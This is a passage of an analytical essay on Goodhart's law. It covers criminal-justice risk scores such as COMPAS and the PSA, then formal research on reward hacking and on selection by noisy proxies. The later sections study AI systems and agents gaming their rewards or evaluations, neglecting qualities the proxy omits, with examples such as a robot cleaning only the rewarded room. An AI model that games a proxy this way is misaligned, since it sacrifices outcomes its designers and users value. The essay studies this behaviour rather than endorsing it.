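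With the Broward County figures, the right-hand side is 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.23 for White defendants. The first factor, which depends only on the base rate, differs most. If White defendants had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 percent, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants.

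Equal error rates would have replaced one inequality with another. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as White defendants, a flagged Black defendant would have a 70 percent chance of a new arrest, compared with 59 percent for a flagged White defendant. A judge who treated all flagged defendants alike would then hold White defendants to a stricter standard.

So both sides could have calculated their main figures correctly. Northpointe's measure matters to an official deciding how far to trust a flag, while ProPublica's matters to defendants who will not reoffend and want to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can satisfy both measures. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in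 the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

These results show that some gap was unavoidable given the recorded base rates, but they don't show that COMPAS is unbiased. The base rates are based on arrests, which reflect the distortions of policing. Barenstein's correction to the data doesn't settle the dispute either, because it hardly changes the two error rates.

The effect of the gap depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives flagged people a harsh penalty and everyone else a mild one. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the harsh and mild penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 days in jail and no flag meant none, Black defendants without a new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than White defendants without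 one. If a flag instead brought a place in a good treatment programme, the same error rates would favour Black defendants.

Adding a fairness measure to the training objective would therefore add another proxy, this time for equal treatment. Someone would have to choose the measure, and a score could satisfy it overall but violate it within smaller groups. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positives persisted even among people charged only with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of past offences. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which seems right, although statistics do show which combinations of fairness measures are impossible.

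### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues present the most optimistic evidence for risk scores in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law allowed judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates.

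The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used differences between judges. Judges in the city receive cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, put the gap in release rates between the most and least lenient fifths of judges at nearly 25 percentage points. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and used the model to pick which of them to jail until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' extra detentions did.

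In a simulation of a citywide rule, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for the outcome that judges should be predicting, which in New York meant a missed court date. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they depend on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

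Kleinberg and colleagues also warned of what they called omitted-payoff bias. A judge may release someone with a high predicted risk because that person has a job or cares for a child. If the model predicts only missed court dates, the judge's decision looks like a mistake, and a rule that would detain the person looks like an improvement. Such a rule does reduce missed court dates, but the harm from losing the job or separating the child from a caregiver may outweigh that gain.

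The researchers checked the outcomes they could measure. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the model was not simply reducing missed hearings by allowing more violence or more unequal detention. The court data did not allow a similar test for lost jobs, children left without a parent or a judge's sense of mercy. These omissions matter less for the option of jailing far fewer people, which would reduce the total harm of detention unless the people it newly detained stood to lose much more than those it released.

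### What happened when judges received scores

Judges receive a score but remain free to disregard it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in its pretrial system (The Intercept, 2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. According to a summary in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018), reforms in the two states had little to no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended less of it for many defendants.

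In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that the introduction of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that there was no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration, and that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest the judges had other objectives.

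Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so a score that predicts well will rate them as risky. But courts have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Virginia's judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, which partly explains why the scores failed to reduce reoffending. Judged only by risk, this leniency was an error, but it may have been correct if young offenders deserve less punishment.

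Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) give firmer evidence. The PSA predicts missed court dates as well as new arrests, using only age and criminal history. Each jurisdiction converts the scores into a recommendation by its own rules. In Dane County, court officials received the PSA in a random half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when they did not. Overall, new criminal activity occurred before the case ended in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly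 either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. Missed court dates and new crime rose only modestly with the scores, so the PSA may not have separated risky from safe defendants well. Bail also seems to have had little effect. They estimate that only about five percent of defendants would misbehave without bail and behave with it. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could not have achieved much, because bail would not change how the other 95 percent behaved.

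*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from the same trial to estimate how often decisions were correct. It counts cash bail as correct only for people who would have missed court or committed a crime without it. Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points but did not improve their accuracy. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting judges decide without them, mainly because more people who didn't need cash bail would have been given it. This test still treats the decision as only a prediction, so it cannot show whether the judges were right about anything else.

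The Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analyse showed a different pattern. It covered 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges there were much harsher than the PSA. They released 18 percent of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 24 percent when they did. The published figures imply rearrest rates of about 16 and 17 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the PSA improved decisions therefore depends on the weight given to the burden of bail. Imai and colleagues find that the more weight this burden gets, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

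A score can also affect richer and poorer defendants differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with an estimated likelihood of reoffending. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. Judges may decide differently in court, but the result is a reason to test how people use a score as well as how accurate it is.

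The field evidence doesn't refute the New York simulation, because the PSA uses only nine inputs and judges could overrule it, whereas the simulation used a more flexible model and assumed that courts would follow it. But the field evidence is a reason not to assume that better predictions will reduce crime or detention once judges have them.

### Better tools or a different goal

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue for keeping the tools. They accept that many existing algorithms are no better than judges and that some have done harm. They blame careless construction, including training algorithms to predict outcomes that don't represent judges' goals, and weak incentives for the governments and companies that buy and build the tools. They compare the tools with human judges, who are often inconsistent. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after unexpected losses by a university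 football team. In a New Jersey study of 960 defendants, judges' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with reoffending over the next 20 years. A flawed algorithm can at least be inspected and repaired, and Ludwig and Mullainathan think it is easier to fix than human psychology.

Other research also suggests that algorithms can predict risk better than people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which untrained people had matched an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets, especially when people were not told after each case whether they had been right. Courthouse News reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Judges are not a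 neutral standard on race either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City to differences in how often judges release White and Black defendants who pose the same risk.

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that any prediction based on an unequal past carries that inequality into the future, whether it comes from a judge's intuition or a formula. Abandoning algorithms would therefore hide the problem without removing it. Mayson suggests that courts respond to a high risk score with support where possible, instead of detention.

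In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), Ben Green objects to the goal itself. He argues that the tools leave officials with plenty of discretion and do not guarantee less incarceration, while their scientific appearance makes existing practice look more legitimate. A jurisdiction that wants fewer people in jail could end cash bail for most charges or fund services without first ranking defendants. In *Compounding Injustice* (2020), Benjamin Laufer uses court records from Philadelphia and finds evidence that incarceration increases the chance of later convictions. If so, a defendant's risk is partly a result of earlier court decisions, and jailing someone because of a high score may raise their score further.

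Much of this disagreement depends on whether one takes it as given that judges will detain people based on predictions. If they will, the relevant comparison is between a score and a judge's guess, and a well-built score has the advantage. Green and Laufer question whether courts should detain people on that basis at all, and a more accurate score does not address their objection. The Dane County estimate gives them some empirical support, since it suggests that bail seldom prevented the behaviour that would justify it.

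### Policy in late 2026

American courts continue to use risk scores, mostly as advice. Imai and colleagues reported in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions provide the PSA to judges. The main legal precedent on using scores in sentencing is still *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to let it determine a sentence, and required written warnings about its limitations. California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessment, but voters rejected it in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited predictions that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other tools for predicting reoffending may count as high-risk under the Act.

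New York City shows how little influence an official tool can have. Its release assessment draws on records of more than 1.6 million arrests. Officials thought judges were setting bail for too many people who would have returned to court anyway, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Goh, Rempel and Weill compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023 (*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*). *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025), which summarises research by the Data Collaborative for Justice, reports that the city's judges do not follow the recommendations and depart from them inconsistently across races.

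Some places combine a risk score with other reforms. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) studies New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, and concludes that reducing the use of jail can strengthen public safety. The reforms there included a risk assessment tool and programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail, so the overall result does not show how much the tool contributed.

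### How far this is a Goodhart failure

Risk scores clearly omit things their designers value, but they are a weak example of Goodhart's law. Training a score selects the parameters that best fit past records, which doesn't affect the people in them. Defendants can do little to manipulate inputs such as their age or past convictions. None of the evidence from Broward County or Virginia shows the relationship between proxy and goal collapsing, which Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect requires. COMPAS predicted new arrests moderately well throughout, and the problem was treating that prediction as if it settled the decision.

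A risk score creates optimisation pressure only when someone uses it to choose between decisions, and judges' freedom to disagree with the score keeps that pressure low. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old despite a high score is acting on a value that the score leaves out. Criminal justice is therefore a limited guide to stronger optimisers, which may act on a proxy with no one in a position to overrule it.

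In the Utah trial, as in most pretrial research, a defendant in jail cannot count as having a new arrest or a missed court date. If a county judged its courts only by these two numbers, the best policy would be to detain everyone until trial, which would reduce both numbers to zero without using a risk score.

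## Why omitted values are sacrificed

A county that detained everyone before trial would give up its defendants' liberty simply because neither of its two numbers measured that liberty. Leaving out a value does not always have this effect, as a toy example shows. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns more reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

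If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen but can no longer rank two plans in the wrong order. A plan that earns more must clean more of those two rooms, and cleaning the kitchen can make up for only one room, so at worst the two plans are worth the same to the owner. Inaccurate values can also be harmless. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and the other rooms 1 and 1.5, but the reward counts all three equally. Any two rooms are still worth more than one, so the reward ranks those plans correctly. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, and the reward ranks those plans in the wrong order.

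### Proxies that never mislead

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if they rank at least two of the policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count as opposite orders. Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting because the two rewards are equivalent (they rank all policies alike) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). A useful simplification of the true reward would be unhackable but neither equivalent to it nor trivial.

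The reward for the attic and the bedroom is such a simplification if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not if it can act at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time. On average, the first earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while the second earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if the rewards are equivalent or at least one is trivial. This follows because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless the two rewards are equivalent or one is trivial, some small change in these frequencies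 raises one sum and lowers the other. Stochastic policies allow that change because their frequencies can be adjusted by any small amount.

Considering only policies whose proxy score is within a small margin of the maximum does not help, because these policies still leave room for small shifts. The same is true of policies that are almost deterministic.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. They change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse a comparison between two policies. At that point the two policies tie, which gives a proxy that misses a distinction but reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the proof, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every comparison becomes a tie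 at the same moment and the proxy is trivial. The corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. The robot has just eight possible cleaning plans, yet a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable.

The theorem about stochastic policies shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will reach it or that it would do much harm. The definition also counts reversals that hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues mention a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its proxy score might be low and its true value enormous, but training on dishes is very unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

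### Trading omitted values for measured ones

To find out what optimisation does to the values that a proxy omits, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, add limited resources. Their model works as follows:

- A state of the world is a list of L attributes. Utility, which plays the part of the true objective, rises with every one of them.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each attribute it includes.
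- A cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a limit are possible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

The system changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. These are the model's only assumptions about the route.

Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending those resources on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the process could not have reached the maximum. An omitted value can therefore be sacrificed without being penalized, because it uses resources and has no weight in the proxy.

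Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the system starts with revenue and quality each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, and it treats the attributes in each pair equally.

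| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much and the designers value both equally. When all four attributes are at 5, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by an equal amount. By the time revenue reaches 7, a small further gain reduces diversity by seven times as much. Utility has then fallen back to 16, and it drops to 14.1 as the proxy gains its last 0.1.

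Final utility depends on how many attributes the proxy omits. If the proxy included only one attribute, utility would end at 10. With three, it would end at 17.3, which is higher than at the start even though the fourth attribute would still fall to zero.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 identifies when the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large. For any utility level, however low, maximising the proxy brings utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy in the model exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. This rules out endless trades in which more and more of one attribute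 makes up for less and less of another.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states at or above the chosen level. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one gives a feasible state with a higher score. This new state must lie below the level, as must every other feasible state that scores at least as high.

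Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the condition. The condition holds if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each additional unit of an attribute costs at least some minimum amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but the squared attributes in its resource constraint keep it from fitting the theorem. Once an attribute falls below zero, its square grows again, so lowering it further uses resources instead of freeing them. Utility at the proxy's maximum would stay at 14.1 even if diversity could be negative.

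Two attributes, x and y, are enough to produce a very large loss. Suppose their sum is at most 10 and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), where e is about 2.718. This function suits necessities such as food, because extra food is worth little to people who have plenty, while a shortage soon outweighs everything else. The proxy is x, and y can fall as low as −5.

| x (the proxy) | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
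| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | −2 | −7.4 |
| 14 | −4 | −55 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |

The starting point, with both attributes at 5, is the best feasible state, so every step away from it lowers utility. Almost two thirds of the loss comes from the last unit of x. If y could fall to −10, utility would end at about −22,000.

If the utility function is x + y instead and everything else stays the same, each unit of y that the system gives up yields a unit of x that is worth just as much, so utility stays at 10. Competition for resources still drives the omitted attribute down, but the large loss of utility comes from diminishing returns. Both theorems also assume that the proxy never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising it along the way can prevent the loss.

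### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong test of when maximising a proxy does harm. He finds it too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak an assumption because Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and compactness does not ensure that it can. Neth's example satisfies compactness and has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy leads to a state with no beauty and a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain for one that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

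The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below some level, every state is at least that good, including feasible states with ever lower attributes. Because compactness ignores the attributes' own lower limits, the set of states at least that good is unbounded and the condition fails. But one could compress Neth's utility function into the range between 0 and 1, which would give it a floor without changing how it ranks any two states. The system would end in the same state, and people would still prefer (3, 3) to it.

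Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that maximising the proxy does not produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

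Neth applies Actual Balance to a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department will end up worse off if its papers currently have some significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance. The county that detains everyone fits the same pattern if universal detention is worse than the present system, no matter how few arrests and missed hearings remain.

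Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. For example, the recommender that starts at a utility of 16 does not satisfy Actual Balance. With no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77, its utility would be 17.3, so losing diversity alone need not lower utility. Optimizing the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. A condition restricted to states where all the omitted attributes are at their minimum would cover this case.

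Neth also measures the loss against the best the recommender could achieve, which helps designers decide whether a better measure is worth pursuing. The best possible utility is 20, and maximising the proxy falls 5.9 short of it. Finding and maximising the true objective would therefore be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 5.9 in utility. Compared with the starting point, the loss is only 1.9. Both figures describe the end of the process, and Neth stresses that the theorems give no information about how quickly a system gets there.

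A proxy can also include every attribute and still be wrong, for example by weighting them incorrectly. Suppose true utility is x + 3y and x² + y² is at most 100. The highest attainable utility is 31.6. Maximizing a proxy that weights x and y equally gives a true utility of 28.3, while maximizing one that omits y gives 10. In this case, the wrong weights reduce utility far less than the omission does.

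Other errors in a proxy that omits nothing can be much worse. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where two switches allow four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. If a proxy matched the first three values exactly but gave the collision a value of 1, a strong optimiser would choose the collision. A proxy can therefore be right about most states and still be disastrous, but the example does not show that training often produces such a proxy. Most documented cases of reward hacking are mild, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the behaviour in them typically "benign but unintended".

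### When maximising a proxy is harmless

Maximising a proxy does no harm if the best state for the proxy is also the best state for people. In an example from Neth, utility is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of resources always does twice as much good when spent on y as on x, so spending everything on y is correct. This result depends on constant returns. If extra units of y became less and less valuable, some resources should eventually go to x.

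Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that attributes compete, so that any resources one attribute uses could have gone to another. In practice, some options improve both the measured and the omitted value, while others trade one for the other. A text reminder can prevent a missed hearing and also keep the defendant out of jail, whereas detention prevents the missed hearing by taking away the defendant's liberty.

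Whether two values compete depends partly on how far optimisation has gone. A wasteful system can be changed in many ways that improve both, so optimising a proxy that counts only one of them may improve both for a while. Once those changes run out, any further gain on the proxy has to make something else worse, so early success with a proxy is weak evidence that pushing it further is safe.

### Workers with unmeasured tasks

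Economists studied this problem in employment long before it arose in machine learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. In factories, pay per item can lead workers to produce more items of lower quality, or to take poor care of the machines.

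The outcome depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which also traces Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to this tradition, calls tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay for the measured task. Leaving aside the risk that workers bear when measurement is noisy, the formula comes down to

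best rate = B₁ + B₂ × d.

The best rate of reward for measured effort is B₁ + dB₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the change in unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort. The value of d is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth 10 to a school and an hour on untested skills is worth 8. If each extra hour on tested skills takes half an hour from untested skills, the best rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If teaching tested skills makes untested skills easier to teach, and each extra hour on the first adds half an hour on the second, the best rate is 10 + 4 = 14. Rewarding a proxy more strongly can therefore be right when doing so also increases effort on the omitted value.

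In an extreme case, the employer should not reward the measured task at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a home for a client. Finishing on time is measurable, but attention to detail is not, and they assume that the job is worthless without it. They assume that the builder cares only about total effort and not how it is divided between the tasks. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the builder's effort away from the details. A fixed wage is better, because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks.

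Research on electronics firms, cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, fits this theory. These firms could employ their own sales staff or use independent representatives, who usually have stronger financial incentives. The best predictor of a firm employing its own staff was how hard it was to measure individual sales. This suggests that firms avoid strong incentives where measurement is poor, though the research did not measure how much damage such incentives would have done.

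### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. An agent's work has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N qualities, with diminishing returns on each.

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which is indifferent to what the proxy leaves out, the agent has partly absorbed the designers' objective. Its behaviour follows a mix of that objective and the evaluation. If the designers give a quality weight w, the evaluation gives it weight r, and λ is the evaluation's influence on behaviour, then the agent acts as if the quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w. For a quality outside the evaluation, r = 0, so the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

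Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unevaluated quality, and puts in less whenever every quality receives some effort. Its work is always worth less than the same budget could have achieved. For a simple example of how large the effect can be, suppose two qualities are equally important and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation includes only the first, with the correct weight.

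| Influence of the evaluation (λ) | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the other quality | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The unevaluated quality keeps some effort as long as λ is below 1, because the first bit of effort on it is very productive.

Wang and Huang call this outcome structurally inevitable, but two features of their model make the claim weaker than it sounds. First, they measure distortion against the ideal division of effort, not against the agent's work before training, so an agent with a larger budget could improve on every quality and still count as distorted. Second, they assume that effort on one quality never helps another. They acknowledge that careful reasoning may improve accuracy and coherence together, which would reduce the neglect, but argue that some neglect would remain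 unless every unevaluated quality depended perfectly on evaluated ones.

They also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight for a quality divided by the designers' weight, to predict which qualities will get too little effort. In their model, this depends on how a quality's index compares with those of the other qualities, since all of them share the same budget. They claim instead that a quality in the evaluation gets too little effort if the evaluation gives it less weight than the designers do. But in the two-quality example with λ at 0.5, lowering the evaluation's weight for the first quality from 1 to 0.9 still leaves it with 78 percent of the effort, well above the ideal half.

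Their second main result concerns agents that use many tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the next. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that checked five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100.

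Scoring the final result as a whole, instead of checking each interaction, might avoid this problem. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the true objective in their model is also a single number, calculated from all N qualities, and an agent trained on it would neglect none of them. A single score is a poor proxy only if it leaves out some of the qualities or gives them the wrong weights.

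## What happens as a proxy is optimised harder

In the example of the content recommender, raising the proxy first increased utility and then reduced it. Whether another system follows the same path depends on why its proxy and its true objective diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by their cause:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the errors in the score.
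- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases in which the familiar relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the designers' own intervention breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure.

Regressional and extremal effects can occur when a procedure picks the highest-scoring candidates from a fixed list, even if nothing reacts to the measure.

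### Selecting for luck

Suppose that a candidate's score M is its true value G plus an error that is independent of G. Both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a mean of 0. The true value has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. For this case Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true value of a candidate with score m is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

A candidate who scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, and the other 0.6 is luck. Only about 9 percent of candidates with this score have a true value of 3 or more. A high score overestimates true value on average, but picking the highest score is still the right choice because each extra point adds 0.8 to the expected true value.

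| Candidates kept | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.77 | 3.01 | 0.46 |
| Top one in a million | 5.53 | 4.43 | 0.35 |

The correlation falls because the remaining candidates all have similar scores, so luck accounts for more of the differences between them. This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but stricter selection never does harm here. The top 1 percent chosen by a perfect measure would have an average true value of 2.67. At every level of selection, the noisy measure achieves 89 percent of the average that a perfect one would.

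Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out a trivial exception. A proxy that overstates every output by the same amount is inexact but still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting on it gives the same result as selecting on their true value.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

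Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm because very large ones are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the same additive model but change the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Exponential errors become rarer by a constant factor with each additional unit of size. Power-law errors have a heavier tail, so huge errors are uncommon but do occur.

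Comparing a good candidate worth 1 with a poor one worth 0 shows why the tail of the error distribution matters. To pass a threshold of 5, the good candidate needs an error above 4 and the poor one an error above 5. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to pass. The normal error has a variance of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the chance of a power-law error above x is 1/x^2.5.

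| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 11 | about 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normally distributed errors, raising the threshold increases the good candidate's advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, it disappears, because an error large enough to put one candidate over a high threshold would almost certainly have put the other over it too.

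El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results follow this pattern. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected candidates approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. When the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true value of the selected candidates levels off. It levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if the average error is 1, little better than the 0.5 expected from random choice.

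Power-law errors can make further selection harmful. With the same evenly spread true values, the average true value of the selected candidates first rises and then falls back towards 0.5 as selection gets stricter. Over part of this range, selected candidates with higher scores tend to have lower true values. This happens because a worse candidate needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more.

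None of this makes selection worse than random choice. As long as the error is independent of the true value, a better candidate is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The harm is that harder selection loses gains that milder selection had achieved.

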